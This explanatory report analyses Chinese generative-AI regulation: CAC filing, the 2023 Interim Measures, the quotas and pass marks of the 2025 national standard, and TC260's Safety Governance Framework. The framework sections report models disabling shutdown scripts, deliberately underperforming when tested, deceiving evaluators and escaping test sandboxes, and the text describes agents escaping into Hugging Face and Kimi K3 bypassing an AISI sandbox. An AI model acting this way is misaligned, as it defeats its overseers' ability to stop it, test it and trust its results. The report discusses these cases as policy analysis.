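# Chinese state regulation of generative AI as a constraint on Chinese frontier labs

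## The claim that Chinese AI developers face no restraint, and who regulates them

China wrote some of the world's first binding national rules on artificial intelligence. The rules began in 2022 with the algorithms that choose what people see in news and shopping apps, and since August 2023 they have also covered generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Before opening a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must normally file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and submit a security assessment. Americans arguing about AI policy nevertheless often assume that Chinese developers work without restraint, and that a country that regulates its own developers will fall behind China.

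### The claim and its uses

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, made this argument on 17 July 2026, a day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American systems on several tests. Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules" if America bogs itself down. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he was arguing against bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, the American developer Anthropic had proposed giving the government power to block models that fail independent safety tests. Axios read the post as a reply to that proposal, warning that America was creating approval requirements that Beijing would never follow.

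Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had drawn a similar contrast in November 2025. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported that he compared the prospect of "50 new regulations" from American states with Beijing's energy subsidies for companies that run Chinese chips.

The same reasoning has been used against very different measures. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that Sacks used it in June 2026 against the idea of an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the American drug agency. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson used it to reject a moratorium on AI development. Qi (2026) responded to his remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump had acted on the same reasoning in May, when he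 called off signing an order on government testing of new models because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. He signed a milder version on 2 June.

None of these remarks is an outright claim that China has no AI rules. Sacks's sentence is literally true, since no American statute binds a laboratory in Beijing. But the argument holds only if Chinese developers bear no comparable burden, so that every American rule handicaps only the American side, and if rules of this kind slow developers noticeably.

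Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, disputes the claim that Chinese developers face no restraint. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) writes that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, and that its companies largely caught up over the same period. This history suggests that heavy regulation and rapid progress can coexist. But Sheehan credits talent, capital and computing power for the companies' rise, and they might have risen faster without the rules.

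*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the other assumption, estimating that the safety rules under discussion in America would add only a percent or two to the cost of training a model. In *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, Carr (2026) argues that advocates of regulation also overlook something. They tend to treat China as a difficult country that will be the last to join a system America and its allies must build first, although China already has filing, assessment and technical standards.

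### What "no restraint" could mean

The claim that Chinese AI developers face no restraint conflates three questions that require different evidence: whether state controls constrain developers in practice, whether those controls cover catastrophic risks, and whether they slow or change frontier development.

Controls bind if developers have to comply, officials check, and a company that fails must delay or withdraw its product. Many foreign analysts have doubted that China's controls meet these conditions. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, described a habit of treating Chinese regulations as meaningless on the grounds that Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can disregard their own rules. He granted that this reasoning has some basis in fact. But it does not show that companies can ignore the rules, since even a favoured company would need the party to waive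 a requirement.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm from AI through help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The race argument is most often made against American safety bills that address these dangers. China's rules grew instead out of concern for the party's control of information. A developer could in principle satisfy a strict regulator on every question about Taiwan without anyone testing whether its model helps with pathogens. If that were usual, Sacks would be wrong about regulation in general but close to right about the kind he was arguing against.

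The effect of Chinese regulation on frontier development is the hardest to isolate, because other pressures can also delay the same companies' models. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, missed the planned November 2026 release of its flagship GLM-5.5. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who attributed the delay partly to American companies becoming better at preventing distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. They said a new American rule on access to chips in overseas data centres could push the launch into 2027. They also said Moonshot expects its six-month interval between major releases to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing power.

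Senior Chinese advisers also show little appetite for a deliberate slowdown. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). He was rejecting calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow frontier work, though he did want regulation that makes systems trustworthy. An adviser's speech is weak evidence of what regulators do, but it fits the claim that Chinese developers face no restraint better than most of the rules Chinese officials have written.

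### The developers and where they stand

Frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose models. China's main ones are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Moonshot; Z.ai, also called Zhipu, a spin-off from Tsinghua University; the smaller companies MiniMax and StepFun; and the technology giants Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including the food-delivery firm Meituan, while competition at the American frontier is largely among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

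How far Chinese labs trail American ones depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one scale, puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI, the American government's testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Kimi K3 cast doubt on such estimates in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as having jumped into the world's top tier overnight. But K3 still trailed in one dangerous skill, cyberattacks. A week after its release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, found that K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

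By the end of the year the gap looked wider again. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead, cites an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. Part of the drop reflects a change of test, since the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version of the index. Artificial Analysis revised it in late October, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished questions. Earlier that month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, had put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. 祁 thinks the new tests exposed weaknesses that older ones had missed, which is plausible because the strongest models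 now differ most on long autonomous tasks.

Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can run and alter the model. Moonshot announced K3 as an open-weight model. This complicates regulation for any government, which can order a company to change or close a chatbot that runs on the company's servers but cannot recall a file that users around the world have already copied.

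### Who regulates

China has no general AI law. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. Several bodies share the work of regulating AI, and none of them deals only with AI.

The CAC is the lead regulator of generative AI. It began by managing online content and became the dominant technology regulator between 2020 and 2022, when the party was disciplining the big internet companies. It drafts most AI rules, runs the filing system and oversees security assessments. Developers deal with it mainly through its provincial offices, which receive their filings and review them first. In April 2026 it opened a nationwide campaign against AI applications that had skipped filing, failed to label their output or spread false information,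 and in June it set up a platform for complaints from the public.

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's direction and turns broad legal duties into technical specifications. For example, a rule may require lawful training data, and TC260's documents specify what to sample and how many failures are allowed.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is responsible for promoting the industry, but it also co-signs rules and takes part in standards work. The commerce ministry controls what technology Chinese companies send or sell abroad, not what chatbots may tell users in China.

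The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, represents economic interests in AI regulation. Its influence grew after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and Chinese leaders saw that their companies had fallen behind. According to a 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, the CAC published a very strict draft regulation on generative AI in April 2023, but the final text in July was much softer after scholars objected in public and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied in private. The NDRC signed it second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and the order of signatures indicates rank in Chinese bureaucracy. Competition with America has thus already shaped Chinese rules, and Sacks would like it to influence American rules in a similar way.

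Chinese AI developers also face some controls outside the AI rules. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that officials in Zhejiang province screen DeepSeek's prospective investors and that some of its employees have handed in their passports. Such pressure restrains a company but does not make its models safer.

### The main instruments

Chinese regulators prefer narrow rules on particular technologies, which they issue quickly and then build on.

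| In force | Instrument | Issued by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms | CAC and three others | Binding rule |
| January 2023 | Provisions on deep synthesis (AI-made or AI-altered media, including deepfakes) | CAC and two others | Binding rule |
| 15 August 2023 | Interim Measures for generative AI services | CAC, NDRC and five others | Binding rule |
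| September 2025 | Measures on labelling AI-generated content, with standard GB 45438-2025 | CAC and others; standards authorities | Binding rule and mandatory standard |
| November 2025 | GB/T 45654-2025, on security requirements for generative AI services | Standards authorities, from TC260's draft | Recommended standard |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law | National legislature | Statute |

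The 2022 provisions created the algorithm filing, a government registry for services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capabilities". The rules on deep synthesis and generative AI reuse both the registry and the phrase, so the provisions affect much more than news feeds. The amended Cybersecurity Law is the first national statute to address AI, though in general terms. Measures on ethics review followed in March 2026, and measures on AI companions in July.

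The last column of the table separates kinds of document that English-language accounts often lump together as "Chinese AI regulation". Statutes and ministry measures bind everyone within their scope, and officials can punish breaches. National standards coded GB are mandatory and have legal force, while those coded GB/T are recommended and have no legal force of their own. In practice this difference can be very small, because regulators use recommended standards to judge whether a company has met its binding duties, and a developer that needs the CAC's consent to launch has little reason to depart from them. Guidance ranks lower still. TC260's Safety Governance Framework, for example, sets out the committee's view of AI risks, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Whether a Chinese text restrains anyone therefore depends on both its legal rank and whether officials use it when they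 decide on a filing.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean "safety" or "security", and translators choose between them inconsistently. They usually call TC260's framework the AI Safety Governance Framework, but use "security" for the requirements in its generative AI standard and for the assessment that developers file. The Chinese titles use *anquan* in all three cases. Sheehan noted the same ambiguity in his 2023 study, in the "algorithm security self-assessment report" required for the registry.

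The Chinese word *anquan* is translated as both "security" and "safety", and either translation can mislead English readers. Much of a "security assessment" concerns what a model says, especially political content, rather than protection against hackers. Until about 2023, the Chinese phrase for "AI safety" mostly meant control of content, not the biological weapons and runaway systems that followers of the Western debate associate with the term. When the party's leadership called in July 2024 for a system of AI *anquan* supervision, some foreign observers took it as a sign that the state would build up its work on the dangers of frontier models, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that months passed without clear signs of a government-connected institution for that work.

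Senior Chinese scientists and policy experts now also use *anquan* for loss of human control, so the term can refer to a forbidden answer about Tiananmen or to a system that nobody can switch off. Only the list of harms in a particular document shows which its drafters meant.

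## What the binding rules and the 2025 national standard require

China's main binding text on generative AI, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has only 24 articles, and many of the duties in it take up a single sentence each. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies details such as how many test questions a developer needs, how much training data to sample and what share may fail. The Interim Measures are still in use. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was processing filings under them in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

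### The duties in the Interim Measures

Article 4 governs what a model may produce. Providers must uphold the "core socialist values", twelve values that the party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must also keep out content that Chinese law prohibits. The article's examples are inciting people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, endangering national security, harming the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false or harmful information. Four further paragraphs require providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and trade secrets, avoid harm to other people's health, reputation and privacy, and make their services more transparent and accurate. Much of this resembles EU law, but the ban on harming the nation's image does not. A developer cannot work out from the text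 which answers about Chinese history or leaders would breach that ban.

Article 7 covers training. Providers must use lawfully sourced data and foundation models (large general models on which others build products), must not infringe intellectual property, and need consent or another legal ground to use personal information. Article 8 covers annotation, in which people label data or grade answers so that a model can learn from them. Providers must write clear annotation rules, train the annotators and spot-check their work.

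Once a service is open, Article 9 makes the provider legally responsible, as the producer, for whatever the model generates. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. A provider that discovers a user doing something illegal must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the case. This second duty is the closest the Interim Measures come to a rule on catastrophic misuse, since planning a poison attack or breaking into a network is a crime. But it begins only when the provider discovers the misuse, and the article doesn't require anyone to find out beforehand whether the model could help with such crimes.

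Officials can inspect a service and demand an explanation of its training data, annotation rules and algorithms. Penalties come mostly from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings and order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

Article 17 is the legal basis for the filing system. It requires services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for social mobilization to carry out a security assessment and complete the algorithm filing created in 2022. The article's text does not require companies to wait for the CAC's approval, and the 2022 provisions allow them to file an algorithm up to ten working days after launch. The stricter large-model filing, in which officials test a model before release, developed in practice from this limited legal basis. Filing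 guidance from the Guangzhou city government treats the two filings as separate procedures but cites Article 17 for the large-model filing. It also describes a registration for services that only call a model someone else has already filed.

### Public services are covered, research is not

The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Selling access through an API, which lets other companies' software call the model, counts as providing a service.

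The duty to assess and file is formally narrower because it applies only to public-opinion services, but in practice the difference is small. *China's New AI Regulations* (2023), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, traces the phrase to a 2018 regulation that covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, short video and any other service through which people can express opinions or organise. The firm thought this could cover almost every internet service and that a security assessment would probably become a condition for launching any AI product.

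The research exemption allows a lab to train a model of any size, test it and use it internally without filing anything under the Interim Measures. The Measures also don't cover services sold only abroad. The research exemption does little to weaken state control over what the Chinese public reads, because the public can't use an unreleased model. But it leaves a gap in protection against catastrophic risk, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its launch, and a lab could lose control of one that it uses only internally.

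The exemption is less useful to a lab that plans a Chinese chatbot, because Article 7 applies to the training of any model that ends up in a public service. Such a lab has to consider the rules from the start when it collects data. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, describes separate new measures that require universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees and have them review AI projects before work proceeds.

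The Interim Measures regulate services and have no provision on publishing a model's parameters. It is unclear from the text whether a lab provides a service if it uploads an open-weight model without running a chatbot.

### What the regulators softened in 2023

The CAC's strict April 2023 draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, differed from the July text on several points that matter to developers.

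| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Public services only |
| Accuracy of output | Output "shall be true and accurate" | Providers take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
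| Security assessment | Before any public service | For public-opinion services |
| Users' identity | Providers must collect real names | No such duty; providers sign service agreements with registered users |
| Prohibited output | Retraining within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal and retraining, with no fixed deadline, and a report to the authorities |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches that other laws do not cover | None of its own |

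The accuracy rule alone could have kept every chatbot off the market, since all language models make factual errors. Removing the fines mattered much less, because the maximum was about $14,000 and regulators kept the power to suspend a service.

The Library of Congress (2023) noted the narrower assessment duty. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, found the final text more tolerant of immature services, and its Chinese-language analysis concluded that the research exemption had greatly reduced the burden on companies while they develop models. The final text dropped a vague ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", but added bans on content that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image. The regulators thus made concessions mainly where the draft would have slowed development or required something technically impossible, and kept most of their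 control over content.

The draft would have required providers to cut off users who broke the law or business ethics, and its examples included writing malicious software. The final Article 14 omits the examples and refers only to illegal activities in general.

### Labels and companions

Two later sets of binding rules also deal with content and user protection. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry a visible label or an embedded identifier. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) lists these requirements among the causes of tougher enforcement this year. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that by early September a national campaign had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation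 and harm to minors. The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They ban virtual partners and family members for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. Providers must also intervene in high-risk situations and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A draft had required a human to take over the conversation in cases such as suicidal thoughts, which AI Safety in China considered hard for companies to do at scale. A week before the rules took effect, the largest developers had begun switching off AI characters, according to the Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta.

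### The 31 risks in the 2025 standard

Developers check their generative AI services against *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is a recommended one, but according to its introduction it supports filing, testing and evaluation. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, whose own services are checked against it, as well as the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, and its editors doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts in an industry with fierce competition and rapid releases.

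The standard lists 31 risks in five categories, which follow the five paragraphs of Article 4 closely:

- A1, violations of core socialist values, has eight: subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and threats to social stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence and pornography; false and harmful information; and any other content that laws or regulations prohibit.
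- A2 has nine kinds of discrimination: by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health, and a residual group.
- A3 has five commercial violations, among them infringing intellectual property and leaking trade secrets.
- A4 has seven violations of other people's rights, such as endangering their physical or mental health, defaming them or exposing their private information.
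- A5 has two, which apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine, finance and critical infrastructure: grossly inaccurate content, and content that is too unreliable to help the user.

Analysts often call A1 the political category. That is fair as shorthand, although it also contains violence and pornography, which American developers filter too.

### Checks on training data

Before collecting data from a website, vendor or open dataset, a developer must examine a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content carries any of the 29 risks in A1 to A4, the developer may not collect from that source. It must sample the data again after collection, and may not train on data that exceeds the same limit. It also needs more than one source for each language and each type of data. If it uses data from outside mainland China, it must combine it with domestic data in a reasonable proportion,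 which the standard does not quantify.

All the data then passes through filters, followed by two spot checks. People examine at least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images, audio, video), and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software examines at least 10 percent of the data of each type, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be clean. A ten-trillion-word dataset could therefore contain 200 billion words of forbidden material and still pass the software check, so a model that meets the standard can still have been trained on a lot of text about Tiananmen.

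Developers need records to support all this. Reviewers check the licences of at least 10 percent of the open datasets, the contracts behind at least 10 percent of data purchases, and the collection records of at least 1,000 items that the developer gathered itself. They check another 100 items for material whose owners had forbidden its collection. They also sample 4,000 items from the whole dataset for personal information and another 4,000 for sensitive personal information. Every item containing either kind needs the person's consent or another legal basis. Few models trained on the open web could meet that requirement if officials applied it literally. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise reported that several Chinese lawyers thought the duties on data tracing and intellectual property were hard to enforce.

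Developers must write separate instructions for annotations that teach a model to perform tasks and for those that make its answers safer. The safety instructions should cover all 31 risks, though the standard makes this an optional item in the assessment. Annotators may not review their own work. At least one reviewer must approve every safety annotation, while task annotations need only spot checks, and a batch found to contain illegal content is void.

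### Keywords, classifiers and question banks

For the remaining checks, developers need a keyword library, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and banks of test questions. They use the keywords and classifiers to filter training data and to screen what users type. The table gives the sizes and pass marks, including those for training data.

| Check | Risks or topics covered | Minimum size | Pass mark |
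|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | A1 to A4 | A random sample, size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | All 31 | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | All 31 | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |
| Keyword library | A1 and A2 only | 10,000 keywords, with 200 for each A1 risk and 100 for each A2 risk; weekly updates | None |
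| Classifiers | All 31 | None | None |
| Questions on general output | All 31 | 2,000 questions, with 50 for each A1 or A2 risk and 20 for each other risk; monthly updates | At least 90% of answers clean, on 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 checked by software |
| Questions the model should refuse | A1 and A2 only | 500 questions, with 20 for each risk; monthly updates | At least 95% refused, on 300 questions |
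| Questions the model should answer | Chinese political and cultural topics, gender, age, occupation, health | 500 questions, with 20 for each topic | At most 5% refused, on 300 questions |

The keyword library and the refusal test therefore apply only to A1 and A2. A developer does not have to show that its model refuses to reveal trade secrets or invade someone's privacy. The test of general output covers all 31 risks, but the minimum quotas reserve 850 questions for the 17 risks in A1 and A2 and only 280 for the other 14. Bit Wise concluded from the same pattern in the 2024 draft that political censorship was the draft's bottom line.

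A model is also tested on questions it should answer, so a lab can't pass by making it refuse everything sensitive. These questions have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. A chatbot that refuses every question that mentions the Communist Party would fail. It has to answer ordinary questions about Chinese politics without producing any of the 31 risks.

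### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built question banks of the minimum size: 2,000 questions on general output, 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It draws 1,000 questions at random from the first bank, and staff find one of the listed risks in 73 of the answers. That leaves 92.7 percent of the answers clean, above the required 90 percent. The developer draws another 1,000 questions, and a classifier flags 96 of the answers. That leaves 90.4 percent clean, which also meets the requirement.

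The developer draws 300 of the questions the model should refuse. The model refuses 287 of them, or 95.7 percent, which is above the minimum of 285. The developer also draws 300 of the questions the model should answer. The model refuses 17 of them, or 5.7 percent, which is above the maximum of 15. Because a developer has to meet every expected result on model output, the two extra refusals make the model non-compliant.

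If the developer then trains the model to refuse less, it might wrongly refuse only 12 questions (4 percent) but correctly refuse only 283 (94.3 percent), which is below the required 95 percent. A third version with 286 correct refusals and 14 wrong ones would pass both tests. Because the sample is small, a model that would refuse exactly 95 percent of the full bank of questions it should refuse would still fall below that threshold in about four random draws out of ten. The standard doesn't limit repeat draws, but a cautious developer would aim for more than 95 percent.

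The 90 percent threshold, which allows one bad answer in ten, looks lax for a country with strict censorship partly because it applies to the model's raw output. Keyword filters and classifiers on the finished service can block many bad answers before a user sees them. The developer also writes the questions, runs the tests and judges the results itself. It can hire a firm to do this, but according to Bit Wise almost nobody does. The authorities then run their own tests and often expect higher scores, so passing under the standard does not guarantee permission to launch.

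### What a pass shows about pathogens and cyberattacks

The standard does not list help with biological weapons or cyberattacks among its 31 risks. A developer could put test questions about them under existing headings, since A1 includes terrorism and a catch-all for other illegal content, and A4 includes endangering other people's health. But the standard does not require such questions, and a developer can fill every quota without writing one.

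Even a developer that did include them could pass with a dangerous model. Suppose it used the residual group in A1 entirely for pathogens and wrote the minimum number of questions. The bank of questions to refuse would contain 20 pathogen questions, and a draw of 300 from the bank's 500 would include 12 of them on average. If the model answered all 12 and refused everything else, it would pass with a refusal rate of 96 percent (288 out of 300). In the test of general output, about 25 of the 1,000 questions would concern pathogens, so even if the model gave harmful answers to all of them, 97.5 percent of its answers could still be acceptable. A model that answered every question on separatism would pass in the same way, though the authorities' own tests could still catch it.

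These averages weight all failures equally. That makes some sense for offensive remarks, which each do little damage, but one useful answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious could do more harm than a thousand insults.

The standard's tests check only whether answers contain prohibited content, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation tries to establish whether a model could materially help someone cause mass harm, for example by guiding an untrained person through laboratory work. A model can refuse a blunt question and still contain dangerous knowledge, which matters especially for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. The data filters are unlikely to remove that knowledge, since a scientific paper on how a virus spreads contains none of the listed risks. The standard also doesn't require red-teaming, in which testers try to trick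 a model into giving forbidden answers. Bit Wise pointed out that under the 2024 draft, a model could pass if it refused a direct question about Tiananmen, even if it answered the same question when the user claimed to be doing academic research.

Passing the assessment is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model poses a catastrophic risk. The model may be harmless, or its developer may have tested it thoroughly for other reasons, but the assessment would not show either.

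### The sentence that disappeared

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), issued in February 2024, did mention such dangers. The national standard builds on this earlier document. In one sentence of its general provisions, TC260 told developers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, to be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves, and to focus on the risk that AI could be used to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

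That sentence had little force even then. TC260-003 was not mandatory, though one of its drafters, Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described it as an important reference for companies doing assessments and for the officials who judge them. More importantly, the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, and the sentence was in chapter 4. Developers had to report on their keyword libraries, question banks and annotators, but not on self-replication or weapons, for which the document contained no tests.

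Three months later, the draft national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), dropped the sentence when it replaced the general provisions with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The 31 risks and the main thresholds stayed almost the same. The final 2025 text restored none of the deleted material and contains no reference to weapons, malware, deception or self-replication.

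The drafters gave no reason in either document. They may have wanted to spare developers a duty that nobody knew how to test, or thought that a sentence without a test did not belong in a standard. TC260 still addressed several of the same dangers later in 2024 in its Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, but the change removed the subject from the document developers use to prepare their filings.

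Other edits also eased the requirements. TC260-003 required companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities, and the 2024 draft dropped that rule. The draft kept a duty to assess the supply chain for chips and software, but the final standard removed it. TC260-003 also required providers to act against users who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day, but providers now choose the number.

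The 2025 standard added a regular check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Like the older duty to monitor a running service for attacks, this check protects the model from outsiders but does little to stop the model from harming other people. The final text comes closest to addressing physical danger in a clause on critical infrastructure, automatic control and medical services, which requires providers to take protective measures "appropriate to the level of risk" but sets no threshold for them.

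## Official documents on catastrophic risk and how much of them binds developers

TC260's 2025 standard omits weapons and self-replication, but the committee has written about catastrophic risk at some length in other documents. Its Safety Governance Framework has covered loss of control since 2024, and the latest version, from September 2026, describes models that deceive their testers and refuse to shut down. China's president and several ministries now talk about keeping AI under human control. Most of these texts are only advice or statements of policy. Officials have cited such dangers to justify one new legal duty on sending technology abroad, which applies to the developers of China's strongest models.

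### Three versions of the Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), its drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, they added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come before this. They also adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle.

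In Version 2.0, TC260 also warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI systems to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it suggested leaving sensitive data from those fields out of training. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this discussion of weapons perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that training inevitably gives models knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. To guard against loss of control, TC260 proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

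TC260's advice on open-weight models was thinner. It recognised that published weights make it easier for criminals to train malicious models, but the only countermeasure it recommended was to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. This would do little to stop criminals from retraining a sound model, and Sheehan and Singer found it unsatisfying.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control.

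TC260 lists deception and disobedience as model defects, alongside hallucination, the invention of facts. It says that to finish a task, a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. It gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Still others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 believes such behaviour makes models harder to interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

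TC260 does not name the models, but both American and Chinese ones had escaped controls that summer. The Straits Times reports that in July, escaped OpenAI agents intruded on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The passage on cyberattacks separates attacks by people from attacks that nobody ordered. People with little skill can now direct complex attacks in ordinary language, and could build and spread weapons that attack on their own. An AI agent pursuing a legitimate goal might also decide on its own to launch an attack and carry it out. TC260 thinks the worst cases could be large incidents that come without warning. It adds that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks and escaped their test environments.

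The general principles contain a commitment to "actively study" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic risk. This is a task for officials and experts, and it requires nothing of developers. The same paragraph describes innovation and development as the first priority. Elsewhere, TC260 calls for timely measures against risks to human survival and development, but it does not tie those measures to a particular model capability or size.

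TC260's framework includes a chapter of safety guidelines for model developers and for people who deploy, operate and use AI applications. The framework calls for a clear division of responsibility among these groups, and for supervised "sandboxes" in which companies can try out new technology and correct their mistakes. Three appendices cover risk grading, agent management and the principles of trustworthy AI. The framework is guidance, so if a developer trained a self-improving model without following it, officials could not punish the company on the basis of the framework alone.

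### How much of the framework has become binding

Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the American standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster. They have some evidence for this. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use.

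The provisions on the dangers closest to catastrophe have not become binding in the same way. Labeling requirements were among the first parts to become binding, and they serve the information control that has driven Chinese AI rules from the start. The 2025 standard's drafters dropped a sentence on weapons and self-replication. A standard for grading risks would not by itself oblige anyone to reduce them, but regulators could change that by attaching duties to the highest grades.

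Sheehan and Singer concluded that TC260 was writing primarily for a domestic audience when it discussed extreme risks in version 2.0, even though every version has come with an English translation. The CAC released version 2.0 during China's annual Cybersecurity Week instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and version 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. Diplomacy may have mattered more to version 3.0, which came out shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump for talks that included AI.

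### A law and an emergency plan

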